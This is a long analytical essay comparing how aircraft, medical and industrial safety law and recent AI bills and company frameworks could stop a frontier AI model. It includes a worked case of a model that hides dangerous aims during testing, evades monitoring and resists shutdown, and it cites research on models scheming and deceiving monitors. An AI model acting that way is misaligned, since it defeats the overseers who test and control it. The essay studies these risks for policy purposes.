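Congress responded in 2020 by ordering changes to certification. Manufacturers must now document how quickly pilots are likely to respond to certain failures. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. The FAA's *N 8110.120*, a notice to its staff, describes another duty, to check at several points during certification whether changes have made a system "novel or unusual".

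The FAA's power to ground the MAX did not depend on the one-in-a-billion limit. As with a British prohibition notice, officials had to decide whether to act, and exceeding the limit did not oblige them to. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing changed nothing. If the fleet were 5,000 aircraft flying 100,000 hours each, the crash rate would be about 30 times the limit. The FAA still let the MAX fly while Boeing worked on a correction. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and later than many other regulators, when new evidence suggested that the two accidents were alike. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after Boeing had redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors.

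### Machine learning

DO-178C works only if engineers can write down what the software should do and trace the code to those requirements. But engineers train a neural network on examples, such as thousands of labelled pictures of runways, and no line of code corresponds to recognising a runway in fog. Code coverage tests also lose most of their value, because the program runs the same calculations on almost any picture. The FAA accepts in *Technical Discipline*, a page on its machine-learning research, that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

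Machine learning also undermines the best argument for process rules, which is that careful work may produce software with no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that nobody can expect fault-free software in self-driving cars, because it uses imperfect learned models for a complex task. The same reasoning applies to a network that detects runways.

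The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), they cover AI that assists people and AI that works together with them, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. The maker would have to declare the conditions in which the system will operate and show that it performs safely within them. In a 2026 account of its approach, EASA also asks for controls on how developers collect, select and label their data. This evidence covers only the declared conditions, whereas verified alignment would have to cover situations that nobody could test.

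Even the declared conditions are hard to cover. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA's earlier guidance suggests dividing them into boxes and checking that the data and the model are adequate in each. If ten factors, such as light, rain and camera angle, each have ten bands, there are 10 billion boxes.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a counterpart to DO-178C for machine learning. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target publication date. According to The Air Current, the first version will cover only models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze, so it excludes systems that keep learning in service.

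The FAA prefers to work from individual uses, according to Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*. It has sponsored research on the hardest cases. One resulting FAA report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), examines a network at the strictest assurance level but states that it is not FAA policy. In late September 2026 the agency had no draft policy on aircraft certification open for comment.

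These approaches can make a network more trustworthy, but testing still cannot confirm a one-in-a-billion limit. Suppose a network classifies 3 million independent pictures without a mistake. By the 3/*T* formula, its error rate is below about 1 in a million pictures. A camera that takes ten pictures a second would take a million in 28 hours, so the test could not rule out an error every 28 hours of flight.

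A maker can reduce its dependence on the network by adding conventional software that checks the network's output and overrides it when it is wrong. That helps to meet the ban on single faults if the checking software can recognise a wrong answer. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review that found no single method sufficient at every level of criticality. Monitoring during flight, mathematical proof and restrictions on the system's design each met only some of the certification objectives.

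## AI laws, bills and company commitments: which can stop a model

Most AI laws, like the rules for aircraft software, regulate how carefully developers work. They require developers to assess risks, describe how they will manage them and report what goes wrong, but few set a level of risk at which a developer must stop. The laws and bills that could stop a model also differ in which stages they cover. Some rules apply only when a developer releases a model to customers, not when it trains the model or uses it inside the company.

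### European rules for high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates some AI systems according to their use. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, sort emergency calls or serve as safety components in medical devices. Under Article 9(5), the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. It must also ensure that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". Like the medical device rules, the article combines a best-effort duty with a test of residual risk that has no numerical threshold.

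"Technically feasible" seems to leave little room for cost. In the Cotton Dust case, the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted "feasible" in a way that let the regulator consider whether an industry could afford a measure, and the word "technically" appears to exclude even that. But Article 9(4) refers to "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the measures, which a provider could cite if a precaution were ruinously expensive.

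Article 9(3) matters more for dangers that nobody can remove, because it limits the whole article to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design or by giving users adequate technical information. Suppose a system that ranks emergency calls puts 1 in 1,000 heart attack patients at the back of the queue by mistake. If better training data would halve that rate, the provider must use it. If nobody knows how to reduce the rate at all, Article 9, read literally, does not cover the risk, so nobody has to judge whether it is acceptable. A court might well reject that reading, because a test of residual risk makes little sense if it ignores the risks that are hardest to remove.

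The provider makes most of these judgements itself. For most high-risk uses it certifies its own system, though AI in products such as medical devices often needs an outside certifier. The provider must be able to document its compliance, so it bears the burden of proof before sale. After sale, national authorities can order it to correct, withdraw or recall a system. Article 82 lets them act even against a system that meets every requirement but still presents a risk, much like a British prohibition notice. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

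### European rules for the most capable models

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". It does not specify how much they must reduce the risks, what they must spend or how much risk may remain. A provider that cut the chance of a disaster from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20 would have mitigated the risk.

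Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that partly fills this gap. Signatories agree to develop, release or use a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They write the criteria themselves, as device manufacturers do.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, it may request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" when necessary and appropriate. It can demand documents and test the model first. If the provider refuses a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion would risk a fine of up to €1.2 billion, which might be less than it would lose by withdrawing its main product.

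The Commission can use this power to stop a model, but no level of risk obliges it to, so the power is not a hard limit. The Commission also has to justify its request, so an inconclusive test would probably leave the model on sale. The power is also aimed at models on the market. Article 55 covers risks that arise during development, but the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. If a company uses a new model only for its own research, the Commission has little to withdraw from the market.

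### What New York removed from its law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in its endorsement of the bill that developers must keep the commitments in their frameworks or face monetary penalties. A promise to stop a model is therefore enforceable only if it is in the developer's framework, and the developer can later rewrite the framework if it publishes its reasons. SB 53 gives no official the power to block a model.

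New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the original RAISE Act, in June 2025. It prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon or a model committing serious crimes without meaningful human involvement. The developer would have had to decide before release whether the risk was unreasonable. If the state's attorney general disagreed, they could have asked a court for an order against the developer and a penalty of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation.

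The ban came closer to a hard limit than anything in SB 53, because a developer that had taken every known precaution could still have broken it. But "unreasonable" is a flexible word. Courts in negligence cases often weigh a risk against the burden of avoiding it, so a developer could have argued that its model was too useful to withhold. The attorney general would also have had to prove the violation, which would have been hard if nobody could measure the danger.

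Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban on deployment and largely follows California's. Developers must publish a framework, comply with it and report serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

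### The FRONTIER Act's two tests

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places more duties on larger developers. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must publish a framework, comply with it and pay for an independent audit every year. A "very large" one, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire an independent verification organisation. The Commerce Department would license these organisations, which would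 assess whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

The bill defines that phrase as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This resembles the benefit-risk test for medical devices, but the people who might die in an AI catastrophe may gain little from the model. The test can also allow enormous risks. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $500 billion a year and a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing a million people. If each death is valued at $10 million, the expected harm is 10,000 deaths, or $100 billion, a year, so the model passes. By contrast, HSE's limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 people is a 1 in 5,000 chance per year.

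Failing the test would not automatically stop a model either. The verifier reports the problem and recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then has seven days to give its opinion of that response. The bill sets penalties for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or respond to it, but none specifically for keeping an inadequate model on sale.

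The verifiers would have some reason to be strict. They would have to be independent of the AI industry, and they would lose their licence if a model they verified fell short, unless they had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction. But they would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

The bill could also lead to a hard limit through the minimum requirements that Commerce must set for company frameworks. These requirements cover how developers choose risk thresholds and decide whether to release or use a model. Commerce might require frameworks to rule out releasing a model whose risk exceeds some threshold. Since developers must comply with their own frameworks, a court could then order a developer to keep such a model off the market. But the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the rule-making power as "narrow", so a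 developer would probably challenge that requirement.

### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act contains its strongest power, which is separate from the benefit test. The commerce secretary may suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve weapons assistance, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. "Imminent" means that the risk is present or impending.

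The secretary can issue a provisional order before going to court, based only on a preliminary determination, and can skip advance notice if the danger is too immediate to allow it. The order covers modified versions of the model and, unless the secretary decides otherwise, later models trained substantially on its outputs. Until a final order replaces it, courts can review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A company that disobeys risks a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully break an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

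The bill lets the secretary issue an order even if the developer has done its best and no corrective action is available. An unsolved safety problem would therefore not excuse the developer, whereas it could under a best-effort duty.

The time limits put much of the burden of proof on the government. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. If the developer requests a hearing on the tenth day, the last day allowed, the secretary has until day 40 to decide the case. The secretary must then issue a final order with written findings by day 45, or the suspension ends. The government may not issue a second provisional order unless the facts have materially changed. If investigators cannot tell by day 45 whether the model presents such a risk, the developer may start using it again.

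That burden is fairly light. The secretary's own department conducts the hearing, where the secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A federal court may overturn a final order only if the order is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Final orders last 90 days, and the secretary can renew them indefinitely by making a new finding each time.

The secretary could therefore keep a model out of use for years, but could also do nothing, because the bill says only that the secretary "may" act. The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, presents the department's limited role as an advantage because specialist verifiers would do most of the work.

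### Anthropic's rival draft

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that the government should be able to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). But in July the company objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to halt models, which helped to delay a Senate bill, according to a report relayed by Newsquawk. On 16 October Politico published a separate, confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

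The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. News coverage focused on the damage and casualty thresholds, which are the same in the FRONTIER Act. The two proposals differ much more in who decides and on what evidence.

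| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| When a court considers the case | After the secretary's final order | Before any block |
| Weight given to the department's judgement | The court mostly defers to it | The court decides "without deference" |
| Who may evaluate developers | Organisations that Commerce licenses | Evaluators that register and certify themselves |
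| Whether Commerce can set standards for evaluators | Yes | No |
| State power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | No explicit ban on suspension | Expressly blocked |

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft put parts of the company's published policy into legal language at the request of congressional offices, and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, so the law should guard against its abuse and courts should "apply a meaningful standard". He compared the procedure to the one for urgent dangers at work, and said the thresholds came from California law.

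The workplace comparison is accurate, but it implies a limited power, because the American labour secretary cannot close a dangerous plant without a court order. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, argues that the government should be able to stop a model first and defend the decision afterwards, because some mistakes, such as permanently losing control of a model, cannot be undone. He adds that a court can at least halt a workplace danger before notifying the employer.

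Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft bill does not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. European device makers can also choose their certifiers, but only from those designated by governments.

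Anthropic's fear of abuse has some basis. Hashim describes the company as the target of "a capricious executive branch", and Mowshowitz says that the government has already taken improvised action against one of its models, Claude Fable 5. But the FRONTIER Act also limits abuse by requiring written findings, short deadlines and hearings, and by banning improvised federal action. The draft gives developers extra protection mainly by making the government prove its case before it can stop anything. Suppose a verifier finds that a model has learned to deceive its monitors, but experts disagree about whether this could lead to mass harm. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary suspend the model and use the next 45 days to investigate, while the draft would let the model stay in use until the government persuaded a judge.

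Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research, but none of these provisions makes a dangerous model easier to block.

Anthropic promised to rewrite the provisions that override state law. Cimino said the new wording would make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. On blocking, he said only that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He thought it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds. On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

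The proposal for federal rules that OpenAI published in June 2026 would require a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate models before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the Center could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. A nuclear operator, by contrast, cannot start a reactor until the regulator has assessed it, even if the regulator is slow.

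### What the companies have promised

Companies have made stricter promises than most legislators have asked for. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The pledge makes no exception for cost. But it sets no penalty for violations, and each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model exceeds them.

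Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. Under it, Anthropic would delay development if it believed both that it had a significant lead over its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The change was lawful because the original commitment was voluntary. Anthropic had also published a separate framework to comply with SB 53, so California can't necessarily enforce commitments in the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy.

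The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is stricter about stopping. If a model reaches a "critical" capability, meaning one that could create unprecedented ways to cause severe harm, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 focuses more on release. When a model reaches a critical capability level, the company prepares a safety case, which an internal body must find adequate before general release. The framework has no equally plain promise to halt development. At all three companies, the people who decide whether to stop ultimately answer to the company, which would lose money by stopping.

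All three frameworks also address what rival developers do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the world may become less safe. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. However, it must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. Google DeepMind says one company's precautions have much less social value if others do not adopt them.

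This reasoning is fairly strong for misuse. If a rival's model already gives terrorists the same help, withholding a second model prevents little. The reasoning is weaker for loss of control, because each model may add a danger of its own. Suppose five companies each have an independent 1% chance of losing control of a model. The chance that at least one loses control is about 4.9%. If one company stops, the chance falls to about 3.9%, so stopping removes nearly all of the risk that company was adding, whatever the others do. A company might still believe that it reduces the total risk by staying in the lead, for example through its safety research, but that claim is much harder to verify.

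The companies have been more cautious when they could not rule out a dangerous capability. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly show that the model did not need them. OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT Agent in July, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google DeepMind runs tests with alert thresholds meant to warn it before a model reaches a critical level of capability. In these cases the developer bears the burden of proof, as a nuclear operator does. But Anthropic and OpenAI responded to doubt by adding safeguards they already knew how to build, and both released their models.

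### Waiting periods and capability limits

In November 2026 Anthropic proposed a rule that would apply however safe a model seemed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model in their own AI research. The other principles cover risk assessment, audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, and the general pace of development, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

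Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company is also delaying its next model by six weeks and moving more than 100 staff to safety work.

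The waiting period is easy to check, and Anthropic cannot shorten it by judging a model safe. But unless another rule applies, the wait also ends on schedule if the model seems dangerous. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a published model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Such forecasts are very uncertain, but this reason does not depend on the exact figures. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the commitment hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate today's systems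 from the dangerous ones, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days.

On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and could pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. This resembles a nuclear licence because a developer without that evidence would have to stay below the limit. Unlike the other company frameworks, it would also bind rivals, so developers could no longer use them as their main excuse for continuing. But it is only a proposal, and its force would depend on who set the limits and judged the safeguards.

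The suggested measure is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. Developers can measure perplexity precisely, but nobody can measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it more capable without making it much better at predicting text. Radiation limits also rely on something easier to measure than harm, but regulators have an estimate of how much cancer each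 sievert causes. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much danger comes with each fall in perplexity, so a developer could stay within the limit while the risk rose.

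## Applying each structure to a developer who cannot verify alignment

A hypothetical company has trained a capable general-purpose AI model and wants to sell it. Its tests have found nothing alarming, but it cannot verify that the model is aligned. The company's experts worry about one catastrophe in particular, in which the model pursues its own aims and kills all eight billion people on Earth. They agree that five things would have to happen: the model has dangerous aims, hides them during testing, gets a chance to act on them, evades monitoring, and defeats every attempt to stop it.

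The experts disagree about how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened. An optimist gives each step a 10% chance in a given year, which makes the yearly risk 1 in 100,000. A second expert says 25%, which makes it about 1 in 1,000, and a pessimist says 40%, which makes it about 1 in 100. Because the probabilities are multiplied together, fairly ordinary disagreements about each step produce a thousandfold disagreement about the total.

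Real estimates of AI risk are no firmer. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify in advance how a system might fail, whereas a general-purpose model can fail in ways nobody has listed. Their paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on how best to model AI risk. Ziosi and colleagues also point out that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control.

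### What the company would owe under a best-effort duty

If no known measure reduces the risk, a best-effort duty requires nothing of the company. It may sell the model regardless of which expert is right, much as the mine owner could leave the roof unpropped when nobody could find the defect in the rock.

A real company would rarely be that helpless, and even a slightly effective measure would be worth a great deal. At £2 million for each death, the catastrophe would do £16,000 trillion of harm. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected harm is £16 trillion a year, so a monitoring system that cut the risk by 1% would be worth £160 billion a year. On the optimist's estimate it would still be worth £1.6 billion a year, and with a disproportion factor of 10 the company might have to spend £16 billion a year on it.

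The duty would also cover how the company built the model. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI researchers' safety cases because too many rest on tests of the finished model. To show that an engine is safe, aircraft engineers cite both its test results and the design decisions made to prevent harm from the start. An AI company could also prevent harm by design if it filtered dangerous material out of its training data or avoided designs that make a model's reasoning harder to read. A company that had ignored these options could not honestly say that it knew of no measure to reduce the risk.

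It is harder to tell whether a measure works. Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method cut scheming (covertly pursuing other aims) from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. The method may have made the model safer, or just taught it to behave well when tested. Under the British burden of proof, this doubt mostly counts against the company. A method with only a 1 in 10 chance of removing 1% of the risk is still worth £16 billion a year on the middle estimate.

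These sums weaken the argument that reasonableness tells developers when to stop. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, objected to a draft of the Act that required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Like the European device certifiers, they thought this duty had no clear stopping point, and they expected companies to pick an arbitrary one and hide their reasons. One adviser had told medical device makers to keep any analysis of economic impact in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test that openly weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and any loss of usefulness. They thought the British test would suit AI well, because it favours safety and AI has a "fat tail" of unlikely but very serious harms.

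Their argument is persuasive for the systems the draft mainly covered, such as software that screens job applicants. But when eight billion lives are at stake, the British test barely limits what the company must spend, because it requires almost any measure that measurably reduces the risk. A reasonable reading of the duty therefore requires almost as much as a literal one.

Feakins and colleagues notice a related problem. If a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears infinite and outweighs everything else in the assessment. They propose the British test as the remedy, since it might let a developer deploy the model once the cost of reducing the risk further was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm really is infinite, no finite cost of reducing the risk is disproportionate. The test then lets the developer deploy only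 when it runs out of measures that work, which does not show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that reducing risk as far as possible is no good if the remaining risk is intolerable relative to the benefits.

### If keeping the model off the market counts as a measure

The UK's Health and Safety Executive does not require operators to consider closure as a safety measure. If the law did require this, an AI developer would have to compare the expected harm from its model with everything it would lose by not selling it.

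Suppose the model would earn the company £50 billion a year. Under HSE's rule, only the operator's own costs count. Even on the optimist's estimate, the expected harm is £160 billion a year, so the company must keep the model off the market whatever the disproportion factor.

The answer changes if the law also counts benefits to the public, as the British taskforce has proposed for the nuclear industry. For example, if the model's medical discoveries would save a million lives a year, the law would count that benefit, worth £2 trillion.

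| Yearly risk | Expected deaths a year | Expected harm a year | Counting only profit | Counting lives saved, factor of 1 | Counting lives saved, factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | £160 billion | Stop | Sell | Sell |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | £1.6 trillion | Stop | Sell | Stop |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | £16 trillion | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | £160 trillion | Stop | Stop | Stop |

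The company may sell the model if the risk is below about 1 in 8,000 with a factor of 1, or about 1 in 80,000 with a factor of 10. The lower factor is easier to defend here because judges developed gross disproportion to compare safety with money. When lives are on both sides, a factor of 10 counts one person killed by the model as much as ten people saved by it.

Larger benefits would justify more risk, but only up to a point. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the model would have to save more than eight million lives a year, or about one in eight of the people who now die annually. At 1 in 100, it would have to save 80 million, more than the total number of people who die each year. The calculation also leaves out future generations, who would never exist after such a catastrophe.

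Counting closure as a risk reduction measure makes the best-effort duty far stricter, but the duty still does not cap the risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency once made a similar comparison for vinyl chloride, and a court rejected it because the agency had not first decided what was safe.

### Where a hard limit would fall

Britain's upper limit on the risk of death for a member of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year. Since the catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk is the chance that it happens. The middle estimate is ten times the limit, the pessimist's is a hundred times, and the optimist's is a tenth. Even the optimist's figure is ten times the level Britain calls broadly acceptable, so the company would still have to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

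Limits on accidents that kill many people at once are stricter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that regulators' limits on the probability of an accident killing 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. The company's model fails all of these limits on every estimate. The Dutch nuclear limit tightens with the square of the number of deaths. Dutch regulators did not design it for human extinction, but extending it to eight billion deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 64 billion trillion a year. No developer could show compliance with a limit anywhere near that.

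The relatively lenient limit on individual risk is therefore the only one that falls between the experts' estimates. The middle estimate exceeds it, and so does the average of the three, which is about 1 in 270 because the pessimist's estimate is much higher than the others. To approve the model on average risk, a regulator would have to be more than 99% sure that the pessimist is wrong, even if it assumed no risk in that case.

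Koessler and colleagues think a limit on risk is the right tool in principle, since it concerns harm directly and stops companies from deciding afterwards that whatever risk they found was acceptable. But they consider current estimates too unreliable for a strict rule, so they would not let such a calculation decide the matter. They recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, and base their decisions mainly on those thresholds. A company that exceeded a risk limit might have to notify its board or the regulator, run more tests or, in a stronger version, get the regulator's permission.

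A company that cannot verify alignment can go ahead if it only has to notify its board, but if it needs permission, it is in much the same position as a nuclear operator applying for a licence. Koessler and colleagues would rely more on risk limits if estimates improved, but the workshop's findings suggest that estimates were still not good enough two years later.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, put more weight on acting before the evidence is complete. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. If the range of uncertainty overlaps the threshold, they recommend collecting a larger sample to narrow the range. That works for an experiment on whether a model helps novices plan an attack, because researchers can recruit more novices, but it does not work for the imaginary company. More tests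 would show more good behaviour under test, which all three experts already expect, and somebody would still have to decide whether the model stays on sale in the meantime.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

Nobody can show whether the risk is above or below 1 in 10,000, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The model stays off the market if the company has the burden, and probably goes on sale if the government has it. A standard of "more likely than not" might help the government, because two of the three experts put the risk above the limit, but a court could dismiss all three estimates as speculation.

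The British best-effort duty requires the operator to prove only that further measures are not worth taking. That helps when it is uncertain whether a measure would work. When no further measure exists, the developer has nothing to prove, however dangerous the model is.

One reason to make the company prove safety is that it can do more to resolve the uncertainty. Suppose a £1 billion study might reveal the model's real aims. If the government must prove danger, the company has no commercial reason to fund the study, because it can already sell the model and the results might force it to stop. Requiring the company to prove safety first gives it a reason, since the study might allow it to sell. Companies also know more about what their models can do. Governments hold some relevant evidence, such as intelligence about terrorists, as Koessler and colleagues note, but that matters less when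 the danger comes from the model itself.

The company might object that the law demands the impossible. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. If no evidence could ever be enough, the burden of proof amounts to a ban, and legislators should say so. Part of the reply is that the company does not have to prove that the risk is zero, and that such a ban ends when somebody invents a way to verify alignment. A developer could also comply by selling a model too weak to carry out the later steps of the catastrophe.

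A more practical danger is that the company will write a long, convincing document that proves little. Feakins and colleagues describe how safety cases can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what a company already wanted to do. The burden of proof protects the public only if whoever reads the document is able and willing to reject it.

### A yearly limit and an imminent danger

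The recent American proposals would let the authorities stop a model that poses an "imminent" catastrophic risk. If a model has a steady 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance is about 3% over 30 years but only about 1 in 52,000 in the next week, which few people would call imminent. A yearly limit covers this kind of risk, but an imminence test may not, unless courts accept that a danger can be imminent because the model is already in use.

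An advantage of an imminence test is that nobody needs to calculate a frequency. If engineers find a model copying itself to outside computers, officials can act at once. But in the catastrophe the experts describe, the second step is that the model hides its aims, so the first clear sign may come too late to be useful.

A yearly limit also needs a rule about which harms belong to which year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might fit the business cycle, but note that developing a biological weapon can take longer. A misaligned model might also wait several years before acting. If the limit covered only harm during the first year of sales, the company could comply just because the harm came later. Regulators could avoid this by counting all the harm that follows from a year's decisions, whenever it occurs.

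The limit must also specify whether it applies to each developer or to all developers combined. If five companies each have a model with a risk of 1 in 10,000, the public faces a risk of about 1 in 2,000. American space regulators once limited each of three dangers from a rocket launch to 30 in a million, then replaced those limits with a single one roughly equal to their sum. A government could similarly set one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all AI developers and give each of the five a share of 1 in 50,000.

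### Judging a model by the risk it adds

The company may argue that its rivals already sell similar models, so regulators should consider only the extra risk from its own. Analysts call this marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a model and the risk in a baseline situation without it. They call the total absolute risk.

Marginal risk is a sensible measure of many kinds of misuse, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies it to models that anyone can download. Koessler and colleagues also prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing problem such as cyberattacks. They add that the increase should be measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

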